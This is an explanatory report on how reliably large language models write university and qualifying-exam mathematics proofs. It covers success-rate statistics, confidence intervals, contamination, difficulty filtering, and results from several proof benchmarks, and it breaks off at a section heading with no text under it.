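# How reliable large language models are on university-level mathematics

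## What it means for a language model to be reliable at university mathematics

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and produce new text in reply to a request. People use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for mathematics, from homework exercises to research questions. The answers usually look finished, with definitions, lemmas, a chain of steps and a closing statement that the proof is complete.

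A student who wants the proof of a textbook theorem, or a researcher who needs a missing lemma, can get a two-page proof from a language model within minutes. Its tone is equally confident whether or not the argument is correct. How likely the proof is to be correct depends on the problem and on the system that wrote it. Published success rates help only if the reader also knows how many attempts the testers allowed, how they chose the problems and what they counted as correct.

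A reliable model must do more than solve a hard problem once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" to mean whether a model consistently produces correct outputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) follows safety-critical engineering and divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and severity of failure. For a proof, consistency means that asking again yields another correct proof, and robustness means that the model still gives a correct proof when the variables are renamed. Predictability means that a bad proof comes with some warning, and severity depends mostly on what the reader builds on that proof.

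### Levels of problem

Advanced undergraduate courses already require full proofs. On a 2025 honors examination at Swarthmore, an American liberal-arts college, students had to prove that a real polynomial g of even degree with positive leading coefficient has a global minimum. A good student can do this in a few lines. Because g grows without bound in both directions, its values outside some interval [−R, R] all exceed g(0). Since g is continuous, it attains a minimum on that closed interval. This minimum is at most g(0), so it is also the minimum over the whole real line.

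The qualifying examination comes next, covering core graduate subjects that many doctoral students must pass before they start research. Harvard University's *The Qualifying Exam* describes three three-hour papers on consecutive afternoons, each with one question on each of six subjects, including algebra and complex analysis. The first question in Harvard University's *Qualifying Examination* (2025) is to prove that every group of size 45 is abelian. (A group is a set with an operation that behaves like multiplication and can always be undone. In an abelian group, the order of the factors doesn't matter.) Sylow's theorems imply that such a group has exactly one subgroup of size 9 and exactly one of size 5. These subgroups share only the identity element, every element of one commutes with every element of the other, and together they generate the whole group.

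The printed solution stops there, without stating that the subgroup of size 9 is abelian. This is a standard fact about groups whose size is the square of a prime, but the proof is incomplete without it. A grader at this level will probably fill it in without comment, though a student in a first course on groups might lose points for leaving it out.

The boundary between these two levels is unclear. Indiana University's first doctoral examinations cover undergraduate analysis and algebra. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its problems by source as well as content. It puts problems from course examinations and undergraduate textbooks in one group, and those from doctoral examinations, graduate textbooks and a college mathematics contest in the other. A label such as "qualifying-exam level" therefore reflects a problem's source as much as its difficulty.

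Short research results make up a further level. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) collected ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet posted anywhere. Each has a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most are lemmas from larger works, and many would not merit publication alone. The questions are new to the public but are not open problems, because proofs already exist.

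Nobody is known to have a solution to an open problem, so referees have no reference to compare a proposed solution with. They may also have to check whether an old paper had already settled the problem. Open problems are not always harder than research lemmas, because some stay open only because few people have tried them.

### Right answers and valid proofs

For a final-answer question, the grader checks only a number or formula, while for a proof problem the grader has to judge whether each step of a full argument holds. The Harvard examination includes both kinds. One of its questions asks for the integral of sin²x/x² over the real line, which is π.

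Final-answer questions are easy to grade because a program can compare a reply with π almost instantly. But a solver can reach π without valid reasoning. It may simply remember the value, or it may replace sin²x by (1 − cos 2x)/2, split the integral in two and evaluate each half with formal rules from a table of transforms, even though both halves are infinite and the split is invalid. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), for which human judges read the arguments behind correct final answers, concludes that accuracy on answers is a poor guide to the ability to write proofs. The question about the group of size 45 already states the conclusion, so all the credit is for the steps.

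Answer keys can be wrong too. Another problem in the Harvard paper is to find a conformal map, one that preserves angles, from the region between two touching circles onto the upper half of the complex plane. The printed solution sends z to e^(2πi(1/z − 1/4)), which covers only a quarter of the plane. The exponent should have 4πi in place of 2πi. A program that compared replies with the printed formula would reject a correct reply.

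Judging a proof takes longer than checking a final answer and leaves more room for disagreement. Kong and colleagues asked experts to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip of notation. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because an early mistake is often harmless and a fatal one may come later. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, removes most of this judgement by accepting a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, but models usually answer in ordinary mathematical prose.

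### One attempt and many attempts

Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so a model given the same question twice can produce a correct proof the first time and a flawed one the second. Three success rates describe this variation.

- The single-attempt success rate is the share of problems that a model solves when testers try each problem once and count every result. Papers often write it pass@1.
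- The best-of-k success rate, or pass@k, is the share that the model solves in at least one of k attempts.
- The all-k success rate, or pass^k, is the share that it solves in every one of k attempts. It measures consistency.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k. Each rate for a whole test is the average of the corresponding value over the test's problems. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that putting the average p into the formulas instead generally gives a different number.

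Two hypothetical models can have the same average accuracy but very different consistency across repeated attempts. Model A always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while Model B solves each problem half the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Best-of-10 success rate | 50% | 99.9% |
| All-10 success rate | 50% | 0.1% |

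For model A, p is 1 on half of the problems and 0 on the others, so repeated attempts at a problem always give the same result. For model B, p is 0.5 on every problem, so the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, as is the chance of ten successes. Putting only the 50% average into the formulas would give model B's figures for both models.

Which model is better depends on the user. Model A suits a student who has learned which topics it handles. Model B has a 99.9% chance of producing at least one correct proof in ten attempts, but about five of the ten will be wrong, so it is much more useful to someone who can easily recognise a correct proof. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the standard way of estimating best-of-k for computer programs, where automatic tests pick out the attempts that work. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024)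 proposed the all-k rate in *τ-bench* for jobs such as customer service, where every customer needs the right outcome. Proofs in ordinary prose have no equivalent automatic test, so someone has to read them.

Someone reading a proof wants to know how likely it is to be correct, given that the system submitted it. This probability equals the single-attempt success rate only if the system always submits something. Some systems abstain, submitting no answer when none of their drafts passes their own checks. If a system submits proofs for 60 out of 100 problems and 45 of them are correct, its success rate over the whole set is 45%, but 75% of its submitted proofs are correct.

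Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of four attempts. Putting the observed 50% into the formulas gives 75% for best-of-2 and 25% for all-2. The standard method instead counts pairs of attempts. Four attempts form six pairs, of which one has two correct proofs, one has two wrong proofs and four have one of each. Five of the six pairs contain at least one correct proof, so the best-of-2 estimate is 83%. Only one pair has two correct proofs, so the all-2 estimate is 17%. For c successes in n attempts, the general estimates are 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) for best-of-k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for all-k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Over many repetitions, these estimates average out to the true values, while putting the observed rate into the formulas gives results that are on average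 too low for best-of-k and too high for all-k.

A handful of runs gives little information about a model's reliability, however the results are counted. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem will fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, so four failures do not show that the model can't solve it.

The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, which can be false. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyzes the case where attempts share a common cause. Suppose two attempts start from the same outline, which is sound half the time. Each attempt succeeds 90% of the time if the outline is sound and 10% of the time if it is bad, so the average success rate is still 50%. But both attempts succeed 41% of the time, instead of the 25% predicted by the formula for independent attempts, and at least one succeeds 59% of the time instead of 75%. Shared causes make a system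 look more consistent and make extra attempts less useful.

### What a small test can establish

Good proof problems take a lot of work to write and grade, so many tests are small. A test of ten problems is a sample from all the problems the testers might have used, and a confidence interval estimates how far the model's score on the sample may be from its success rate on that whole population. For right-or-wrong results on small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval.

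The usual textbook interval takes the observed share s and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where n is the number of problems. With 9 correct out of 10 it runs from 71% to 109%, which is impossible at the upper end. With 10 out of 10 it shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if ten problems had proved the model infallible. The Wilson interval turns the question round. It collects every true rate r for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) of r. Solving for r gives the end points:

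(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a score of 7 out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the model might fail more often than it succeeds, or it might rarely fail. The interval runs from about 60% to 98% for 9 out of 10, and from about 72% to 100% for 10 out of 10. A score of 70% on 200 problems would narrow the range to about 63% to 76%. The "95%" means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh sets of problems, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true success rate.

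Rankings based on ten problems are unreliable. Suppose one system solves nine of them and another solves seven of the same nine. If a coin toss decided which system solved each of the two problems where they differ, one system or the other would get both half the time.

Running each problem more often reduces only one source of uncertainty in a test's average score. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of that score into two parts. With M problems and N attempts at each, the variance is (V + W/N)/M, where V measures how much the success chance p differs from problem to problem and W, the average of p(1 − p), measures the luck within a problem. Model B has the same chance on every problem, so V is zero, and making a hundred attempts at each of ten problems instead of one cuts the standard error from 16 percentage points to 1.6. For model A, W is zero, so the standard error on ten problems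 stays at 16 points however often the testers repeat them, because the uncertainty comes entirely from which ten problems they happened to draw.

### How the choice of problems moves the score

All of this assumes that the problems are a fair sample of what the reader cares about. If they aren't, running more attempts or computing a better interval won't correct for it.

Contamination is the presence of a problem or its solution in a model's training data. University mathematics is highly susceptible because textbook exercises circulate with solutions and departments post old exams. Harvard's 2025 exam is online with its answers, so a later model may have been trained on many copies of the problem about the group of size 45. Contamination doesn't invalidate a correct proof or harm a student who only asks about standard exercises, but it means the model's score no longer predicts its performance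 on problems without a public solution.

Testers can partly guard against contamination. Kelly and colleagues publish about a fifth of their questions and hold back the rest. The First Proof mathematicians used questions whose answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum. They posted their own answers in encrypted form and released them about a week after the questions. Publishing the questions lets everyone examine them but makes them unusable for later tests. A small risk of contamination remained because the AI companies kept conversations from preliminary trials for some days, even though the mathematicians had switched off data sharing. Looking up a published theorem during the test, as a human mathematician would, is not contamination, and First Proof allowed systems with web access to do it.

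Difficulty filtering, by contrast, lowers scores. Testers choose problems that existing models failed or struggled on. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Kong and colleagues had models write several proofs of each candidate problem and dropped problems whose proofs an automated checker consistently judged correct. Filtering is sensible because a test on which every model gets full marks cannot distinguish between them, but the resulting score no longer describes performance on ordinary coursework. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 examination problems, and the testers remove 80 of those 90 because older models already solved them dependably. The model solves 10 of the remaining 20, so its published score is 50%, even though it still solves nine in ten typical examination problems.

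Filtering can also bias comparisons between models. The filtered set contains disproportionately many questions that are hard for the models used in the screening, which puts them at a disadvantage against a newer model with different weaknesses.

### Models and harnesses

A reported score may belong to a model alone or to a harness, which is software that calls one or more models many times to split up a problem and to draft, check and revise a solution. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as code that calls publicly available models, and treats a single call with a single prompt as a special case. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an evaluation of such a system tests the harness and the model together.

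A harness might draft ten proofs, compare them and submit one, which counts as one attempt by the harness but ten by the model inside it. Suppose the model is model B, whose drafts are each correct half the time. If the harness always selects a correct draft when there is one, its single-attempt success rate is 99.9%. If it picks a draft at random, the rate is 50%, and the other nine drafts were wasted money. Most of what such a simple harness can add therefore depends on how well it separates correct proofs from incorrect ones. More elaborate harnesses can also feed criticism back into the next draft, and then the simple formulas do not apply because the attempts are no longer independent.

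A person can do the same job by hand. Someone who runs a model ten times and posts the one good proof has shown a best-of-10 success, but readers who don't know about the other nine runs will easily mistake it for a single attempt. Reporting bias, the distortion caused by successes becoming public more often than failures, has the same effect across many users, even if each runs the model only once.

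## Course and qualifying-examination proofs: AdvancedMathBench and two single-subject tests

A test with a fixed list of problems avoids this kind of reporting bias if the testers publish every result. Three such tests, published between December 2025 and July 2026, cover proofs from university courses. AdvancedMathBench, the newest, covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and part of the graduate one. Of the other two, one covers only randomized algorithms and the other only graph theory.

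### The problems in AdvancedMathBench

The proof-writing part of AdvancedMathBench contains 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at qualifying-examination level. In the full paper, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scores 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the qualifying ones. Secondary reports often give other figures, which come from the abstract that Kong and colleagues first posted. That abstract gives a total of 296 problems and reports the same GPT-5.5 setup as the best model, with scores of 75.8% and 66.1%.

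One of the undergraduate problems concerns two positive semidefinite matrices A and B (real symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues). The task is to prove that AB = 0 exactly when the trace of AB, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 0. If AB = 0, its trace is clearly 0. For the converse, there are symmetric matrices P and Q with A = P² and B = Q². Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so tr(AB) = tr(PPQQ) = tr(QPPQ). Since QP is the transpose of PQ, this trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries of PQ. If the sum is 0, then PQ = 0, and so AB = P(PQ)Q = 0.

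A qualifying-level problem in analysis requires more theory. The task is to prove that a harmonic function u (one whose Laplacian Δu is zero) is a polynomial if it also defines a tempered distribution, which roughly means that it does not grow too fast. The Fourier transform turns Δu = 0 into |ξ|²û = 0, so û vanishes away from the origin. The first part of the problem shows that any such distribution is a finite combination of derivatives of a point mass at the origin, and transforming back gives a polynomial. A student who knows the theory can write this proof in half a page.

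The two groups differ in subject as well as level. Probability, mathematical analysis and differential equations make up about half of the undergraduate problems. The 45 harder problems include 14 in graph theory, 12 in geometry and topology, and only five in analysis. Lower scores on the harder problems may therefore be partly due to the change of subject.

These problems also all passed the difficulty filter described earlier, so the scores are lower than the same models would get on an ordinary problem sheet.

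### How AdvancedMathBench scores a proof

Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting, with output limited to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). It was told to write a complete proof in numbered steps and encouraged to admit uncertainty. It was also warned that citing research results not taught at school or early in a bachelor's degree would earn a zero. That rule suits a contest better than a doctoral examination, where candidates may use graduate theorems. A model that followed it literally would have been at a disadvantage on the harder problems.

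An automated grader scored the proofs. Before that, Kong and colleagues had human experts label 888 proofs written by models. The experts saw the problem, an official solution where one existed, and several model verdicts, which they were told not to trust. They marked the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, and passed doubtful cases on for discussion. The team then trained an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, to reproduce this kind of judgement. General-purpose models graded less well, mostly because they accepted too many flawed proofs.

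The team had experts label more proofs, choosing ones on which the grader's verdicts were uncertain. Most of these proofs were flawed, and after training on them the grader accepted only 57% of correct proofs. Adding more correct proofs to the training data brought this back up to 81%.

The final procedure runs the grader eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs do. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, requires only two favourable votes out of three. A single run accepts 81% of correct proofs, and all eight runs accept 79%. If the runs were independent, all eight would accept only about 19%, so the runs nearly always agree with one another. Requiring unanimity reduced the share of flawed proofs accepted from 23% to 15%. Most of the grader's false acceptances therefore recur on every run, and extra runs will not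 remove them.

These rates allow a rough correction of the published scores. If q is the true share of correct proofs, the grader should accept a share of 0.794q + 0.15(1 − q). Setting this equal to GPT-5.5's 64.5% gives q = 77%, and for the qualifying problems 48.9% gives q = 53%. So the published scores are probably somewhat too low. The correction is uncertain because the two rates come from only 94 proofs and may be different for GPT-5.5's proofs than for the mixture the grader was tested on.

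The standard is also strict, since experts called a proof fully correct only if it had no errors, not even recoverable ones. By that standard, Harvard's printed solution to the problem on groups of size 45 would probably count as flawed.

### What the models scored

| Model | Undergraduate (200 problems) | Qualifying (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 64.5% (129) | 48.9% (22) |
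| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% (118) | 40.0% (18) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0% (96) | 20.0% (9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% (93) | 17.8% (8) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% (41) | 2.2% (1) |

The numbers in brackets are how many problems each model solved, calculated from the percentages. All are whole numbers, which is consistent with one scored attempt per problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, matched Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.0% on the qualifying problems, despite a lower undergraduate score.

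The scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by only four of the 45 qualifying problems. Their 95% Wilson intervals are about 35% to 63% for GPT-5.5 and 27% to 55% for Claude, so their order could easily be due to chance. The 14-problem gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much harder to attribute to chance. The undergraduate score is more precise because it is based on 200 problems, and GPT-5.5's interval there is 58% to 71%.

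Kong and colleagues also sorted GPT-5.5's 94 failures by cause. In the largest group, 27 failures, the proof aimed at the wrong conclusion. In an example of this type, a model treated a true statement as false and tried to find a counterexample, although the statement follows from the implicit function theorem. That response would be right if the problem were misprinted, so a mathematician should recheck these 27 cases.

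In another 14 failures, GPT-5.5 misread the problem, typically by replacing |x| > M with x > M, which leaves out the negative numbers. Unjustified leaps account for 13 failures, unjustified assumptions for 10, and a computational error for only one. The much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B failed 177 times, with 41 unjustified leaps and 11 computational errors. GPT-5.5 seems to avoid most small slips, and its remaining failures more often come from a flawed plan.

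### A proof with one fatal step

One failed proof in the expert-labelled set looks convincing. The problem is to prove, by a variational argument, that the circle has the smallest perimeter among smooth simple closed curves enclosing a given area. A variational argument uses the way the perimeter changes when the curve changes slightly. If a curve has the smallest perimeter, the first-order change must be zero, just as the derivative of an ordinary function is zero at a minimum inside an interval.

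The model's proof sets this up correctly, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the area fixed. By step 5 it has shown that any curve with a vanishing response has constant curvature. It makes a small sign error here because it measures curvature against a normal vector on the right of the curve but uses the formula for one on the left. The curvature is constant either way, and the expert marked the error as recoverable.

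Step 9 then concludes that a minimizer must be a circle and that the circle therefore has the smallest perimeter. The expert marked this step as fatal. The argument shows that a shortest curve must be a circle if one exists, but not that one exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer, because a largest positive integer could not be smaller than its own square, and only 1 meets that condition.

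Nearly every line of the proof is right, and a reader who already believes the theorem will probably miss the gap. Some lecturers might accept the proof, because introductory courses on the calculus of variations often take the existence of a minimizer for granted. Whether it counts as a success depends on what the course expects.

### Exercises from a textbook on randomized algorithms

*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 253 exercises from all 14 chapters of *Randomized Algorithms*, a 1995 graduate textbook by Rajeev Motwani and Prabhakar Raghavan. A randomized algorithm makes random choices as it runs, and most of the exercises are about probability. According to the abstract, the top models scored about 66% and the others about 40%, but the individual results are more spread out.

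| Model | Correct | Wrong | No proof returned | Correct, share of all 253 | Correct, share of returned proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 168 | 79 | 6 | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 157 | 43 | 53 | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 120 | 113 | 20 | 47.4% | 51.5% |
| Grok-4 | 84 | 36 | 133 | 33.2% | 70.0% |

(These counts are sums over the chapters. The paper's own totals for Claude are 89 wrong and 5 missing, which would make 262 exercises, and its total of wrong proofs for Gemini is one too low.)

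Grok-4 scored lowest by a wide margin across all exercises, at 33%, but the last column shows that 70% of the proofs it returned were correct, a higher share than for Claude or GPT-5. Most of its failures were exercises for which it returned no proof. The testers gave each model five minutes, then ten, then twenty, and recorded a failure if it still had no proof, so the 33% partly reflects speed. The proofs Grok-4 returned may also have been mostly for easier exercises, which would inflate the 70%.

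Scores varied greatly between chapters. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each proved 14 of the 15 exercises in the opening chapter. In chapter 12, on parallel and distributed algorithms, they proved 2, 12 and 6 of the 28 exercises, respectively. An average over the whole book is therefore a poor guide to how well a model does on either chapter.

The grading is the weakest part of this study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked first, graded all the proofs, including its own. It marked each one 1 for correct or 0 for wrong, without giving a reason. Humans checked a random 20% of the verdicts, which would be about 160 of the 800 returned proofs. If they disagreed with no more than 20% of the verdicts in that sample, the team accepted the whole batch. Otherwise, the team discarded it and ran the evaluation again.

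That tolerance is loose. If one in five verdicts on Claude's 247 proofs were wrong, the grader would have misjudged about 49 proofs. Claude's true score would be 47% if all of these were false acceptances and 86% if all were false rejections. Real errors would partly cancel, but Claude's 19-point lead over GPT-5 is no bigger than the error the check would allow. Rerunning a failed batch also gives an unreliable grader another chance to pass by luck.

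The first exercise in the book asks how to produce fair coin flips from a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. John von Neumann's solution is to flip twice, output heads for heads-tails and tails for tails-heads, and start again if the two flips match. The two useful outcomes each have probability p(1 − p), so the output is fair, and the procedure needs 1/(p(1 − p)) flips on average. All four models derived this average correctly.

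Part (b) asks for an extension that gets as many fair flips as possible out of n flips of the biased coin. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude all split the n flips into pairs, applied von Neumann's trick to each pair and wrongly gave this method as optimal. With four flips, for example, heads-heads-tails-tails and tails-tails-heads-heads are equally likely, so they could yield a fair flip, but the pairing method discards both. Gemini's answer gave the general principle that all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely, so the order of the flips can supply the fair bits. The grader rejected one proof by GPT-5 and one by Claude in that chapter, and their proofs of part (b) would have deserved rejection.

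The transcription also caused problems. The team turned each exercise into a theorem to prove, and a human checked the wording. The second exercise concerns the number of random bits that a sampling method needs. In the transcribed version, the worst-case number "is determined", so there is no definite claim for the model to prove or the grader to check.

### Graph theory from definitions to graduate proofs

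*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on graph theory, the study of networks of vertices joined by edges. Its 63 problems come from Reinhard Diestel's graduate textbook and a university course in Barcelona. Of these, 31 cover definitions and basic properties, 21 cover algorithms and the structure of graphs, and 11 require graduate-level proofs. *GTBench* left out problems that needed a drawing, had an ambiguous statement or lacked a verified answer. None of these exclusions depended on how well models did, so the scores do not have the downward bias of AdvancedMathBench.

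| Model | Basics | Algorithms | Graduate proofs (human graders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.8% | 57.1% | 81% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76.7% | 28.6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 38.1% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 23.8% | 0% |

These results are for a plain question with no instruction to reason step by step. The often-quoted 82% for GPT-5 on graduate proofs means that GPT-4o, used as an automated grader, passed nine of eleven proofs. The Wilson interval runs from about 52% to 95%. The 95.8% on basics does not match any whole number of problems out of 31, but it does match 23 out of 24. The testers excluded problems on which the connection to a model kept failing, which may have removed several from GPT-5's score.

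The testers' choice of models and settings explains part of GPT-5's lead. GPT-5 ran with medium reasoning effort, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a light, fast model whose extended reasoning is off by default.

GPT-5 did worse on the undergraduate algorithm problems than on the graduate proofs, which makes sense given the tasks. Many of the algorithm problems are long hand calculations. In one type, the model must rebuild a tree from its Prüfer sequence, a list of n − 2 labels that encodes a tree on n vertices. It joins the smallest label missing from the list to the first label on the list, crosses both out, and repeats. For the sequence 4, 4, 4, 5, this joins 1, 2 and 3 to 4, then 4 to 5, and finally the two remaining vertices, 5 and 6. A single mistake gives a different tree and earns no credit. The graduate problems require a short argument from a well-known textbook, and a model may have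 seen that argument in many versions.

Graders gave each wrong answer exactly one of five labels:

- Type A is an invented or misstated definition or theorem.
- Type B is the right method with a mistake in carrying it out.
- Type C is an unsuitable method.
- Type D is an argument that starts well and stops early.
- Type E is a refusal, which never occurred.

Most errors are type B, including 89% of GPT-5's errors on the algorithm problems and 85% of Claude's. Llama, the weakest model overall, more often chose an unsuitable method (type C), which accounts for 45% of its errors on basics. On the graduate proofs, the models also gave incomplete arguments in addition to making execution errors. All five had trouble with a problem on odd cycles in 3-connected graphs, where they typically identified the right lemma but did not finish constructing the four cycles that the proof needs.

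A different experiment suggests that finding the key idea is the main obstacle. In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 182 very hard final-answer questions, once alone and once with a short statement of the key observation behind the solution. With the hint, GPT-5.4 went from 67% to 87% correct, and every other model gained at least 17 points. In 84% of all failures without the hint, the model also could not name the key observation when asked directly.

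The two findings are compatible if the obstacle depends on the problem. A model answering a question about Prüfer sequences is told the method, so it can only go wrong in the execution, but on a hard problem it has to find the method itself. The pattern is less clear for the strongest model, GPT-5.4, which named the key observation for 82% of the questions but answered only 67% correctly, so it got some wrong despite having the right idea.

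### How far the graph theory graders agreed

Three mathematicians with experience of teaching graduate courses graded all the graduate proofs in GTBench without knowing which model had written them. Each gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and then decided separately whether the proof counted as correct. Nader and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

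κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For answers to the plain question, the three pairs of mathematicians had kappas of 0.77, 0.69 and 0.57, an average of 0.68. When the models were instructed to reason step by step, the values were more spread out, at 0.83, 0.52 and 0.48. Kappa between GPT-4o and each mathematician was about 0.5 for answers to the plain question.

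The human graders passed about a quarter of the proofs on average, so two of them would agree about 63% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.68 therefore means they agreed on roughly 88% of the 55 proofs and disagreed on six or seven. They would have disagreed with GPT-4o on about eleven. Much of the disagreement was about partial credit, because mathematicians can differ on whether a gap is small or means the proof is missing.

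The automated and human scores were nearly the same for GPT-5 but not for Mistral Large 3. The automated grader, GPT-4o, passed 27% of Mistral's proofs, while the mathematicians passed 12%. Gemini's answers were hard to grade because they averaged nearly 4,000 words, compared with 243 for GPT-5, and the mathematicians reported difficulty finding the core of the argument.

### Why the three sets of scores do not line up

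GPT-5 scored 47% on the randomized algorithms exercises and 81% on GTBench's graduate proofs in graph theory. Its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 49% on the qualifying problems of AdvancedMathBench, a third of which are in graph theory. These scores don't show that the newer model is worse at graph theory, because the tests differ in difficulty and grading. AdvancedMathBench discarded problems that were easy for models, and it rejects a proof if any of eight runs of its grader fails it. GTBench kept easy problems and used human graders who could forgive a small omission. The two studies that included GPT-5 also ran it under different time limits and possibly at different reasoning settings.

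Comparisons between models within one test are safer, because the problems and the grader are the same for all. But the 45 qualifying problems and the 11 graph theory proofs are too few to separate models unless the gap between them is large. In the randomized algorithms study, the grader was also one of the models tested, so even the order of the top two is doubtful.

The most useful comparison would be between levels of mathematics, since a student wants to know where a model stops being dependable. On AdvancedMathBench, every model in the table above scores lower on qualifying-examination problems than on undergraduate ones, and the weaker models drop more steeply. On GTBench, GPT-5's performance dips at the middle levels. These results can both be true because a problem's difficulty for a language model depends on more than its academic level, including how long a calculation the model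 must complete without error.

### How dated the scores are

The models in these tests are old by the standards of December 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer systems are stronger than even GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a collection of research-level questions with checkable answers. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Astra has also resolved or substantially advanced decades-old open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The scores of 47% on textbook exercises and 49% on qualifying problems are therefore no longer sensible estimates of what the best models can do.

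As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no published scores on any of the three tests for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. It is therefore unknown how much these models improve on earlier ones at ordinary written proofs at this level. FrontierMath does not measure this, because it checks final answers rather than proofs.

The nearest recent evidence comes from proofs in Lean. *AutoformBench* (November 2026) takes its problems from 24 advanced textbooks. In a repeat study on 72 of these problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 in each of three runs, about 60%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved between 36 and 38. For each model, 69 of the 72 problems had the same result every time. GPT-5.6 Sol thus solved 42 problems in all three runs (an all-3 success rate of 58%) and 45 in at least one (a best-of-3 rate of 63%). Both rates are close to those of model A in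 the earlier example.

A model that scores 60% here would not necessarily fail 40% of the same exercises on paper, because Lean often lacks the definitions that an advanced textbook relies on, and the model has to build them first. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 passing solutions, 73% introduced new definitions and 93% used auxiliary lemmas. About 94% of the relevant code was supporting material outside the proofs that the benchmark graded.

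Running the older tests on the newest models would help, but contamination will be harder to rule out. Xing and colleagues trained models on 709 problems from doctoral qualifying examinations held between 1991 and 2026, each with a human-written proof, and other developers can collect the same public exams.

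## Repeated attempts, reworded questions and false theorems

Most of the scores so far come from one attempt at one wording of each problem, so they don't show whether a model that answers correctly once will succeed again on a similar question. Testers can check this by asking the same question several times, or by changing its numbers and wording so that a remembered answer no longer fits. They can also ask the model to prove a false statement and see whether it offers a proof.

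### Homework problems with new numbers

*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 problems from the online homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, covering 16 subjects from arithmetic and calculus to abstract algebra. The system gives students different numbers to stop them from copying, so a small program generates each question together with its answer. The benchmark uses three versions of every problem and counts the problem as solved only if a model gets all three right. This is an all-3 success rate, except that the numbers change between attempts. All the problems ask for final answers, with an average of nearly three per problem.

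| Model | Average over the three versions | All three versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-72B | 57.0% | 45.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.5% | 37.0% |

The best of the 23 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, drops about 12 points, from 68% to 56%, when it has to get all three versions of a problem right. It would score only 31% if it had the same 68% chance on every problem, so its successes are fairly consistent. Xu and colleagues also examined 100 problems that o1-mini had missed at least once. It failed all three versions of 56 of them, and their count of 231 wrong answers implies that it got one version right for 19 problems and two for the other 25. Scaled up to the whole test, these figures suggest that o1-mini solved every version of a little over half of the problems, no version of about a quarter, and only some versions of the remaining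 fifth.

Xu and colleagues treat success on all versions of a problem as the mark of "true reasoning", arguing that a solver who understands a method can apply it to any numbers. This standard is too strict, because people who understand a method still make slips. On 100 of the same problems, students got 56.5% right on their first submission and 96.1% by their last.

The test also limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, while AdvancedMathBench allowed 64,000. A long calculation may not fit.

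### Altered Putnam problems

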